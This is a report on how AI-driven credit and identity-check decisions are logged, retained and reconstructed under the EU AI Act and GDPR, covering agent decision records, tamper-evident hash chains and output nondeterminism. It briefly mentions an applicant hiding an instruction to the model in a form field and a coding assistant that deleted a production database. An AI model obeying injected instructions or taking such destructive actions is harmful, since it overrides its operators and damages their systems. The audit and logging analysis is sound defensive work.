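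The 2026 amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Firms must now take measures to support their employees' "AI literacy", but according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26's separate competence requirement for overseers of high-risk systems is unchanged.

Other laws already regulate how banks govern themselves, and a bank that complies with them counts as having met the AI Act's duty to monitor the system. A bank that builds its own scoring system is also a provider, but it can meet most of the requirement for a quality management system by complying with those same laws.

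#### When the bank becomes the provider

A bank can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts another kind of AI system to a high-risk use. If the bank's staff used a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants, the bank would take on all the duties that normally fall to the vendor, including the technical documentation.

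The amended Article 25 requires the original vendor to give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. But a vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, and many vendors will presumably put that in their terms. The bank would then have to document a system that it can't inspect. Article 25 also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about access and information. This might help the bank, but it is unclear how the requirement fits with the exemption.

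### What Article 12 leaves open

None of Article 12's three purposes is to explain or reconstruct an individual decision. The vendor could design a log that records software errors, version changes, applications with unusual values and weekly shifts in the average score. That log would help the bank notice that the system was going wrong, but it might omit the woman's score of 0.41 and the debts and job change that went into it.

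The AI Act is more specific about logs for remote biometric identification. They must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. An investigator would then have much of what they need to reconstruct a match and attribute it to someone. The Act has no such list for credit scoring or recruitment, so the log of a loan refusal need not name anyone.

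Article 12 could be read more strictly, because discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights and a bank can hardly tell whether a model disadvantages older applicants without individual scores and ages. A vendor that takes this seriously will probably log every score and its main inputs. The bank will usually keep the application for its own purposes. But the vendor decides what is relevant, and a detailed log may later be used as evidence against it.

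The wording has other gaps. Article 12 requires that a system be *able* to record events, and the articles on retention cover only the logs it has generated. No article expressly requires the bank to leave logging switched on, although the vendor's instructions, which the bank must follow, could require it. Article 12 also does not require tamper-evident logs. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but a bank that edits its own logs is not an outsider. The SEC's audit-trail option for brokers is much stricter about tampering.

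### The standards that should fill the gaps

The EU leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which the European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a firm that follows the standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities start by assuming the firm meets the requirements the standard covers. Firms may comply in other ways, but must then show for themselves that they meet the requirements.

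The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The standard does not specify which events a vendor should log. It mainly serves Article 17, which requires vendors to have written procedures for testing, record-keeping and assigning staff responsibilities.

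Two other documents are meant to do that. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, supplies the technical foundation, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). In June 2026 the international standard was at its final draft and the European one had just gone out for comment.

An earlier draft of the international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists triggers that should produce a log entry. Some come from ordinary operation, such as errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes. Others come from human oversight or from automated monitoring, such as the detection of drift or unwanted bias. If every request and outcome is logged, the woman's application would appear in the log, which Article 12 does not guarantee. The entry's contents would depend on which information the standard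 requires and which it only recommends. The draft also says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and that logging adds cost and can slow a system down.

The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, responds to that uncertainty by having providers keep reassessing which events to log. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to happen, so a missing approval could count as one. But it defines traceability under Article 12 narrowly, as being able to reconstruct how the system was functioning well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. In the loan case, an authority could confirm from such a log that version 3.2 was the version the vendor had sold and that the bank used it for car loans, but might still be unable to find out why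 the score was 0.41.

Under this draft the provider also chooses how much traceability is appropriate, but more serious hazards carry extra requirements. If a harm is irreversible, for example, the logs have to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A lost job might count as irreversible, but a refused car loan probably doesn't, since the applicant can try elsewhere.

These standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key texts ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus. The European logging standard is still forecast to miss the target, with publication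 expected on 30 May 2027. A companion standard on human oversight is also unfinished, and the German standards body DIN (2026) took public comments on the draft until 7 October.

The committee is in effect deciding what a lawful log contains, but outsiders find its work hard to follow. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the human-oversight draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in late November to make the process more transparent.

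The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on the duties is to follow.

### How long to keep the records

The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Whichever party controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. If the scoring system runs on the vendor's servers, that party may be the vendor, so the bank would be wise to secure access to the logs in the contract. The retention period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose, so six months won't always be enough. Banks must keep logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

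Six months is a short time to keep the log of a loan decision. An applicant may not suspect discrimination until she compares her case with other people's a year later, and a pattern across thousands of refusals can take longer to emerge. By then the log of her case might have been lawfully deleted, though an authority could still read how the vendor designed the model.

The GDPR limits the obvious remedy of keeping logs for much longer, because logs contain personal data. A firm may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. This limit takes precedence over the AI Act, whose six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data-protection law.

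The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. For the first six months, the bank can generally justify keeping records by citing its duty under the AI Act. After that it needs another reason that the GDPR recognises, such as a legal claim it may have to defend. Keeping every refused applicant's full file for ten years in case somebody asks would be hard to justify. But a bank that deletes everything promptly may be unable to defend itself, or to show an applicant that the bank made a mistake.

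Removing names solves only part of this. Both draft logging standards define a de-identification process that breaks the link between a log and the person it concerns. The bank can then study patterns for years, but it can't find the woman's entry when she complains. If it keeps a separate key that restores the link, the data remain personal data under the GDPR. A sensible compromise might be to keep complete logs for a limited period, then only the score, the version and the main reasons, and to suspend deletion whenever somebody complains. It is hard to predict whether a data-protection authority would accept the periods a bank chose.

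The conflict is sharper for sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a allows firms, under strict conditions, to use such data to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Their records must state why they needed the data. Years later, an authority could still read that justification and any test results in the technical documentation, but it could not rerun the test on the same data. Protecting people's privacy seems to justify this limit, even though it makes the vendor's account of its bias tests harder to check.

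### When the duties start

The amended Articles 111 and 113 on EUR-Lex set these dates:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under EU product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
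| Already on the market or in use, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Recital 39 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which collects the legislators' reasons for the amendment, explains that the exemption for existing systems applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If the vendor lawfully sells its scoring system to a single bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same system to other banks in 2029 without meeting the logging or documentation requirements. Article 111 exempts "operators", which includes deployers, so those banks would have no duty under the Act to keep the system's logs or assign overseers, though other laws would still apply to them.

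The exemption ends when the design changes significantly after the start date. A recital in the original Act equates this with a "substantial modification", defined partly as a change that the first conformity assessment did not foresee. An exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment, so the definition doesn't help much. It is unclear whether retraining a credit model on last year's loans would end the exemption. A vendor would argue that new data do not change the design. If authorities disagreed, vendors would have a reason not to retrain old models even as they became less accurate. Products built on language models may lose the exemption sooner, because their vendors tend to replace the underlying model often.

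### Was the delay justified?

The legislators argue in recitals 2 and 40 that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. This argument is fairly persuasive for logging, because in August 2026 a vendor would have had to design its logs without a finished logging standard and might have had to redesign them a year later. In some countries it would also have had no working authority to ask.

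The Commission originally proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards. The legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but leave little room for delay. The Commission cited the quality management standard in the Official Journal about three months after its adoption in July 2026. If the logging standard is ready on schedule in May 2027 and the Commission cites it as quickly, vendors will have roughly three months to adapt before the duties begin.

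One objection is that the EU postponed easy duties along with hard ones. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to put a competent person in charge of a scoring system or keep the logs it already has. This objection has some merit, although Article 26 relies partly on the vendor's instructions, so starting the bank's duties first would have been awkward. The delay also leaves applicants with sixteen months in which a lender has no duty under the Act to keep any log of how its system was working. Firms that prepared for 2026 are at a disadvantage too, since their slower competitors avoided the expense.

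The exemption for existing systems is harder to defend, because its effects will outlast the delay. The original Act exempted only systems on the market before August 2026. The amendment moved that cut-off along with the start date, so every scoring system launched in the extra sixteen months can remain exempt from these rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The EU could have delayed the start date but kept the old cut-off, which would have required vendors of those newer systems to comply from December 2027.

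## Can an AI agent's decision be reconstructed from its records?

The US banking guidance and the EU AI Act both leave firms to work out what the record of a single decision should contain. For a conventional credit score, the record needs only the inputs, the model version, the score and the cut-off. An AI agent may read several documents, query outside services and exchange messages with other agents before it reaches a decision, and a reviewer has to recover all of this to reconstruct the decision. Firms can make that possible, at least for what the agent saw and did, but they have to build a system to record it.

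### What the record needs to contain

Before the bank can lend to the woman who wants a car loan, it has to check that she is who she claims to be, which banks call a "know your customer" or KYC check. Suppose it gives this job to an AI agent. To reconstruct the check later, a reviewer would need:

- *A case identifier* on every entry, so that someone who starts from her complaint can find everything that belongs to it.
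- *The prompt and context as assembled.* Software usually builds a prompt from a template, the applicant's details, retrieved passages and earlier messages. The template alone doesn't show what the model read.
- *Retrieved documents with their versions.* A link to the bank's identity policy will open today's policy, which may differ from the one in force in March.
- *The model and its configuration*, including the exact version, the settings and the tools available to it.
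- *Tool calls and their results*, with the values the agent sent and the data that came back.
- *Messages between agents*, because one agent's summary may be the only version of the facts that another agent receives.
- *Policy checks*, with the rule and the result. Otherwise nobody can distinguish a check that the case passed from a check that never ran.
- *Human approvals*, with the person's name, what they had in front of them and where their authority came from.

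*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes recording an agent's objectives, permissions and governing policies before it starts work, so that a reviewer can see what it could have done as well as what it did. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) adds updates to the agent's memory to the record. If an agent carries information over from earlier applicants, the woman's outcome may depend partly on somebody else's case. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that software should write each entry when the event happens, rather than assemble the record after the job is finished.

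Authority is probably the hardest item to record well. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a confirmation, which is a click that the agent's own interface logs, from a grant, which is a permission that a separate authorisation server issues after a signed-in person approves it. In their invented email example, a proper grant names the recipient and includes a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The server logs the approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logs the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and fingerprint. A reviewer can then use records the agent didn't write to confirm that the person approved sending this document to this address. A single grant can cover a batch of documents, so the person doesn't have to approve every email.

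The table below is an invented record of the woman's identity check, case number KYC-20418. The last column shows what an ordinary debugging log might contain for the same events.

| Time | Decision record | Debugging log |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Agent version 2.3 starts an identity check for a car loan. It may use three tools: document check, credit-bureau lookup and policy search. | Run 7f3a started, with no case number |
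| 09:14:03 | The document check reads her driving licence and returns her name, birth date and address, with a fingerprint of the scan. | Document check succeeded |
| 09:14:04 | The policy search returns version 12 of the identity policy, which the compliance team approved on 3 March. | Search returned one document |
| 09:14:05 | The bureau lookup sends her name and address. The bureau returns a different address. | Lookup succeeded in 480 milliseconds |
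| 09:14:06 | The bureau agent reports an address mismatch and a possible recent move to the coordinating agent. | Nothing |
| 09:14:07 | The full prompt and the full reply, with the model's exact version and settings. | Model name, length of prompt and reply |
| 09:14:08 | Policy check: section 4.2 requires a second proof of address after a mismatch. | Nothing |
| 09:14:09 | Outcome: refer to a person, because of the mismatch. | Outcome: refer |
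| 11:32:40 | J. Marsh, whose role in the bank's access system lets her clear address mismatches, views a utility bill and approves. | Status changed to approved |

An engineer could tell from the last column that every component worked, but the column doesn't show an examiner why the bank wanted a second proof of address, which version of the policy required one, or whether Marsh was entitled to accept a utility bill. The examiner would also have to work out that run 7f3a was this woman's case.

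Cheng and colleagues print a log of this kind from an agent that writes emails. It includes the model's name, the rule that a person must approve each draft, and a request to change the date of an event. But it doesn't include the prompt or the draft, so a reader can't see what the reviewer was looking at when the request came in.

### An identity-check system in production

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* describes an attempt by Guda and colleagues to build the fuller kind of record for a US consumer credit product. Before the lender began using agents, staff and rule-based software handled about 100 identity checks a day, and the median case took two to three days. Reviewers worked across several systems and wrote unstructured notes, so the lender could reconstruct the reasons for some refusals but not others.

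In the new system, a coordinating agent runs four others in a fixed order. They verify the identity document, fetch credit-bureau data, and check whether a policy on bank transfers applies and whether the applicant needs extra verification. The coordinating agent then recommends that the lender pass, refer or reject the applicant, and gives reasons. People handle the referrals.

Software extracts the fields required for the check and replaces personal details with tokens before sending anything to the outside company that runs the model, so the model never receives a raw document. The agents look up the lender's policies in a store of versioned documents, and a person must approve each new version before the agents can retrieve it.

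#### Five conditions for every case

Guda and colleagues set out five "control invariants", meaning conditions that must hold in every case:

1. *Case-bound continuity*: every consequential step carries the same case identifier.
2. *Least-privilege tool access*: an agent can use only the tools that its role and task allow.
3. *Current-policy grounding*: every step that depends on a policy uses the approved version in force at the time.
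4. *Inference-boundary redaction*: no raw document or personal data reaches the model.
5. *Decision-evidence reconstruction*: a reviewer can recover the tools, policy, redactions and deciding factors from the case identifier alone.

The second condition came from experience. The agents first ran under service accounts with far wider permissions than any single check required, and the lender's access reviews found permissions that no job role justified. Nobody had found an agent misusing them, but the lender couldn't show an auditor that its agents had been *unable* to exceed their task, and no log of their actions would have shown that.

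When the agents finish a case, a final check fetches every event recorded under the case's identifier. It checks for gaps in the numbering, then confirms that the policy, the redaction records, the tool calls and the decision are all present. If something is missing or breaks a condition, the case goes to a person and the automated decision doesn't take effect.

Guda and colleagues prove that this check returns "complete" exactly when all five conditions hold, and conclude that compliance is decidable from the case identifier. They use "compliance" to mean meeting the five conditions, which is narrower than complying with lending law. The theorem is also less powerful than it sounds, because the check works by testing those conditions one after another, so its result should be expected to match them.

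The theorem assumes that every tool call and model call passes through the controlled route. It also assumes that the log has a field for everything the conditions test, that nobody can rewrite the log, and that the systems supplying the answers, such as the list of current policies, are correct. If an engineer's script calls a tool directly, the log has no record of the call, and the check can still return "complete". Guda and colleagues regard such bypasses as the main practical danger.

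The published algorithm logs hashes of what each tool received and returned. Nobody can recover the data from a hash, so the lender needs to store the data separately, and can use the hash to confirm that its copy is genuine. Reviewers also can't detect every manipulation from the record. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction to the model in a form field. A reviewer who compares the outcome with the policy will notice this only if the instruction pushed the outcome away from what the policy requires.

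#### How many cases the agents handled

About four in five cases went through automatically on the same day. Human reviewers finished the rest within a week, so some of those applicants may have waited longer than under the old process.

The four-in-five figure leaves out applicants who never reached a check. The product required two working contact channels, such as a mobile number and an email address, and about one applicant in nine had only one. Including them lowers the automated share to roughly 71% of applicants. They were excluded at intake and never became cases, so they presumably have no case identifier. A lender that can reconstruct any case from its identifier may still have no decision record for these applicants.

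#### What went wrong

The most serious failure involved an out-of-date policy. The compliance team had dropped the extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. While the new version waited in the system for sign-off, the agents kept retrieving the old one and putting applicants through checks they no longer needed. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

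The final check would probably have passed these cases, because the old policy still had approved status. Even if the records had been complete and accurate, down to the version number, a reviewer would have had to compare them with the compliance team's files to see the mistake. Guda and colleagues suggest that the compliance team's effective dates should override approval status, and that cases should go to a person whenever a newer version of the policy is awaiting sign-off.

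The other failure was that nobody could reliably match the tool logs in the first version of the system to cases, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant couldn't find out which documents and checks had led to the rejection. The engineers made the case identifier compulsory in every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. After that, internal audit could reconstruct the full chain of tool calls for any case.

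#### How much one deployment can show

The people who built this system also wrote the account of it, and they don't name the lender. Their account is decent evidence that a firm can turn unmatched logs into records its own auditors can follow. It is also decent evidence that a policy can become outdated without anyone noticing, since builders have little reason to invent an embarrassing failure.

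The account is weak evidence of how well the system works or how common these problems are. Guda and colleagues don't report error rates, how many cases the agents handled, or how many customers the old policy affected. The lender's records are confidential, and the code they published runs on synthetic data. The decision records satisfied internal reviews, but the account doesn't describe any test by a supervisor or a court.

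The account by Guda and colleagues is also unclear on two points. At one point they credit internal audit with discovering the unmatched tool logs, and at another they credit the engineers' integration work. They also describe the sign-off step as both the cause of the policy failure and the remedy for it. The lender may have improved an early version of the step, but they don't make this clear.

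### Why agents leave less evidence than rules do

Guda and colleagues had to add most of their evidence-keeping to the agents themselves. Solozobov (2026) offers a reason this is necessary in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*. He lists six kinds of evidence about a decision: its context, its logic, the boundary between one outcome and another, signals of its quality, any override or escalation, and its timing. He then asks which of these a running system produces without extra tools.

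| Type of system | Kinds of evidence produced by default | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Machine learning with human review | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Several cooperating AI agents | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

A rule engine's rules contain both its logic and the boundary between outcomes, so a firm that keeps the rules and the inputs has nearly everything it needs to reconstruct a decision. A firm can also store a machine-learning model's fixed weights, but nobody has written down the model's boundary, and explanation tools only approximate it. Putting rules around the model restores some of the evidence. For example, the car lender's cut-off of 0.45 is explicit even if the score of 0.41 is hard to explain.

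When AI agents work together, outcomes emerge over many steps. Each agent may keep its own logs in its own format, and the only record of what authorized an agent to act may be a prompt that the software later discards.

Machine learning with rules scores higher than machine learning with a human reviewer, even though it can run without one, so more autonomy doesn't always lower the score. Solozobov's explanation is that a rule that escalates a case leaves a structured trace of what triggered it, while reviewers have discretion over when and why they step in.

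Solozobov assigned all 24 ratings himself, based on the general properties of each design, and tested no live systems. The zero for agents also depends on his strict definition, which gives no credit for partial evidence. With half credit, agents score 0.17 and rule engines 0.92. He expects that better logging could make four of the six kinds of evidence partly recoverable for agents.

He also exempts tightly constrained agents with fixed patterns of delegation from the zero score, and the identity-check system fits that description fairly well. The lender arguably got usable records by making its agents behave more like a rule engine. This suits a routine check but gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive for other work.

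#### Attempts to measure the gap

Solozobov has since tried to quantify the problem in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*. He took example records in six widely used formats for agent activity and ran them through a program that checks what a later reader could recover. The agent's action was fully recoverable in all six. The policy behind it was recoverable in three, and the model's reasoning in none. He used one handmade example per format, so the results illustrate the formats but provide little evidence of how firms use them.

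*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) applied a similar method to 140 synthetic scenarios. Records were on average 85% complete for a single agent working inside one well-instrumented system, and 54% for several agents working across systems. The paper also applied the method to three public incidents, including one from July 2025 in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database. The evidence for each incident was 57% complete. Public sources established who had acted and what had happened, but not which policy or permissions had allowed it.

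Even these percentages are inflated, because the method gives full credit for reasoning that nobody can observe. Without that credit, the score for the three incidents falls to 43%. He also wrote the synthetic scenarios around his own theory of what goes wrong, so they can't confirm that theory.

His most useful idea may be the "container fallacy", the assumption that a firm has enough evidence because it has a log. In *DEMM-Bench*, a set of 64 synthetic cases, a rule that accepted any case with a trace of the agent's activity overstated the evidence in 75% of them, and a rule that looked for a ledger did so in 50%. Those rates reflect how he constructed the cases, but the mistake is easy to make in practice. The lender's first tool logs would have passed a test that only checked whether logs existed.

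### What a hash chain can prove

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the records. Tamper-evident logs usually guard against that with a *hash chain*: each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the first entry uses a fixed starting value. In symbols, the hash of entry *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*entry*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

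where *H* is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which nobody can work through comfortably by hand. A toy version is enough to show the idea: multiply the previous hash by 10, add the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Let the starting value be 5.

Suppose the log of the woman's identity check has three entries: the policy version (12), an address-match score (41 out of 100, where 80 is a pass) and an outcome code (2, for "refer").

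| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version: 12 | 10 × 5 + 12 = 62 | 62 |
| Address match: 41 | 10 × 62 + 41 = 661 | 79 |
| Outcome: 2 | 10 × 79 + 2 = 792 | 16 |

If an employee changes the address match from 41 to 91 to make the referral look like a mistake, a verifier who repeats the second calculation gets 711, which leaves a remainder of 32. The stored hash is 79, so the verifier can detect the edit. If the employee replaces 79 with 32, the third calculation becomes 322 and leaves 31, but the stored hash is 16. If the employee also replaces 16 with 31, the whole chain is consistent again, and repeating the calculations no longer reveals the edit.

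The defence is to give someone outside the bank a copy of the final hash, 16, soon after the system writes it. *BioFirewall* (2026) adds that the outsider should also keep the number of entries. The first two entries form a valid chain by themselves, so without the count, a log cut off after them looks like one that only ever had two entries.

In the toy function, an address match of 138 gives the same hash as 41, because the two numbers differ by 97. Real hash functions are designed to avoid this weakness. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries that share a SHA-256 hash.

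Another defence is to mix a secret key into each hash, so that someone without the key can't compute a valid replacement. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 trial alterations of a ten-entry log, including edits, deletions from the middle and reordering. The check caught all 500, as the mathematics predicts when the attacker lacks the key. A bank that holds the key could still rewrite its own log, so an outsider who distrusts the bank needs the outside copy.

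#### False entries and missing entries

A hash chain protects an entry only from the moment the system writes it. Suppose the software misreads the bureau's reply and records a match of 91 from the start. The hashes are then 62, 32 and 31, the outsider receives 31, and every later verification succeeds even though the entry is false.

If the software never records the address check, the outcome directly follows the policy version. The calculation is 10 × 62 + 2 = 622, which leaves 40. The resulting two-entry chain is valid and matches the outsider's copy of the hash and the count. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

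Zhao and colleagues report an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's records. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. This was a single test with planted faults, but the result is unsurprising because the hash chain has nothing to compare the entries with.

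The credit bureau's log is the obvious second record of the identity check. If the bureau logged a reply of 41 and the agent logged 91, comparing the two logs would expose the error. The comparison would also expose the missing entry if a lookup appeared only in the bureau's log.

A second record doesn't settle every question. In another part of Zhao and colleagues' invented case, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. Neither log shows whether the agent sent the fourth or a person did, using the same account. The firm also loses an hour of its approval log when it moves its data to new storage. Because that evidence is gone, a reviewer can't conclude that nobody approved the email sent in that hour.

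Two accurate logs can also match when the underlying data is bad. Solozobov gives the example of a payment that should receive a fraud score of 0.85 but gets 0.62 because the customer's history is out of date. The system lets the payment through, and the record accurately shows the data it used. Because the record looks like that of any ordinary payment, nobody has a reason to open it.

### Records on an outside company's servers

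Many firms rent their models, so some of the evidence may be on the provider's servers. A bank can save what it sends to the provider and what comes back, but it generally can't make the provider disclose what happened in between. Solozobov counts this among the limits of his own proposals. Better logging helps only if every party to the decision takes part in the logging.

The bank must also know which records it is responsible for saving. According to Solozobov's comparison of formats, tool calls by Anthropic's Claude appear inside the conversation with the model, not in a separate trace. A customer who doesn't keep the conversation has little to reconstruct the calls from. OpenAI's software for building agents records a trace by default, but the customer can turn tracing off.

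Providers delete logs on their own schedules, which can vary with the product and the contract, and a customer worried about privacy may prefer a provider that keeps none. If the bank relies on logs that a provider deletes after 30 days and the woman complains in the fourth month, the bank will no longer have the prompt or the reply, even if its own record of the outcome is complete. When several companies hold parts of a record, reconstructing the case may be possible only until the first of them deletes its part.

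The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs may not solve this, because it applies to the provider and deployer of a high-risk system, and a company that only supplies the underlying model may be neither. A bank could negotiate a longer retention period in its contract with the supplier, but then a second company would hold its applicants' data for longer.

Replacing personal details with tokens, as the identity-check system did, eases the privacy problem. But the provider's log is then useful only while the lender keeps the table that links tokens to people.

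It is safer for a bank to keep its own copy of each full request and reply, saved under the case identifier when it is sent or received. While the provider's logs last, the bank can use them as the second record to check its own. Saving the exchange doesn't preserve the model, which the provider may withdraw or change long before anyone asks about the decision.

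## Would the system make the same decision again?

Even a full record of the woman's case can't show whether her refusal was a fluke. If an AI agent read her bank statements and recommended that the bank turn her down, but would have recommended approval an hour later on the same papers, she has a reasonable complaint, however accurate the record is. A reviewer may therefore want to run the agent again on the same papers. The reviewer may also want to change one fact, such as her postcode, to see whether the recommendation changes, but can learn little from that test without knowing how often the recommendation changes when the facts stay the same.

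A replay normally reproduces a conventional credit score. If the bank puts the same data through version 3.2 of its scoring model, it will get 0.41 again. Language models often give a different output for the same input, even with their deliberate randomness switched off.

### Why the same prompt can produce different text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

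In practice, rounding can keep a system from repeating a decision. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 to 1010. Real systems keep more digits, but they do billions of additions for every token.

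The order varies because providers process many customers' requests together in batches. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), batch size affects how the software divides each sum among the processor's cores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had attributed the variation to the order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines Lab thinks this misses the main cause, because a graphics processor that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. If the whole batch were the same, the output would be too. But a bank can't control who else uses the server, and it can't put other customers' requests in its own decision record.

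The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so after a switch the rest of the text can be completely different.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one small reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers) had a standard deviation in accuracy of about 9 percentage points on a 30-question mathematics competition, or roughly three questions. Using 32-bit numbers eliminated the variation on that test and nearly eliminated it on others, but they take more memory and computing time.

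### Identical text and identical decisions

Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". An auditor who required identical text would have failed this model for differences like this one, even though both statements are true.

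The company then replaced the routines whose order of addition depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the replacement routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of how often a model's text changes with how often its answer changes. The researchers gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with everything else unchanged. One model's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. The other's text changed on 484 and its answer on 16. So between 1% and 3% of answers depended on how busy the server was. That share is small, but if loan decisions behaved the same way, a lender with 100,000 applications a year might worry that 1,000 to 3,000 of its decisions depended on server load.

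*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) applied a stricter standard, counting two outputs as the same only if the text was identical. It tested five models on financial tasks that included client summaries, database queries and questions about company filings, with 16 runs for each combination of model, task and temperature, 480 in all. At temperature zero, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters produced identical text every time. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 75% of runs on the filings questions, and GPT-OSS-120B in 12.5% of runs on every task (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 36%).

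"LLM Output Drift" concludes that small models are uniquely suited to regulated finance and that inconsistency comes with a large model's architecture, but the evidence doesn't support this. Qwen3-235B is nearly twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, yet it gave identical outputs once Thinking Machines Lab changed the software that ran it. The unstable reasoning model in the study by Yuan and colleagues had only 7 billion parameters. Sixteen identical runs are also consistent with a true repeat rate as low as about 81%. A bank that chose a weaker model to get identical wording could end up making worse decisions.

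Making output repeatable slows systems much less than it did then. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, widely used software for running models. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request needing repeatable output, in a batch of 11, cut the server's throughput by 56%. By November, Xin and colleagues had a system that took only 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard software. The system guarantees identical output only for the same model on the same set-up with the same fixed settings, so a bank would have to preserve all of these.

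### Agents repeat decisions more often than steps

An agent has more opportunities to vary, because each step depends on the results of earlier steps. If an agent takes 20 independent steps and each repeats with probability 0.98, the chance that all of them repeat is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For a 95% chance, each step would have to repeat about 99.7% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and many differences don't affect the outcome, so this calculation is a better guide to whether the agent would repeat its path than to whether it would repeat its decision.

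Experiments on agents fit this pattern. On 23 July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases, half compliance alerts and half data errors. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
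| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, the values sent to them and their results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

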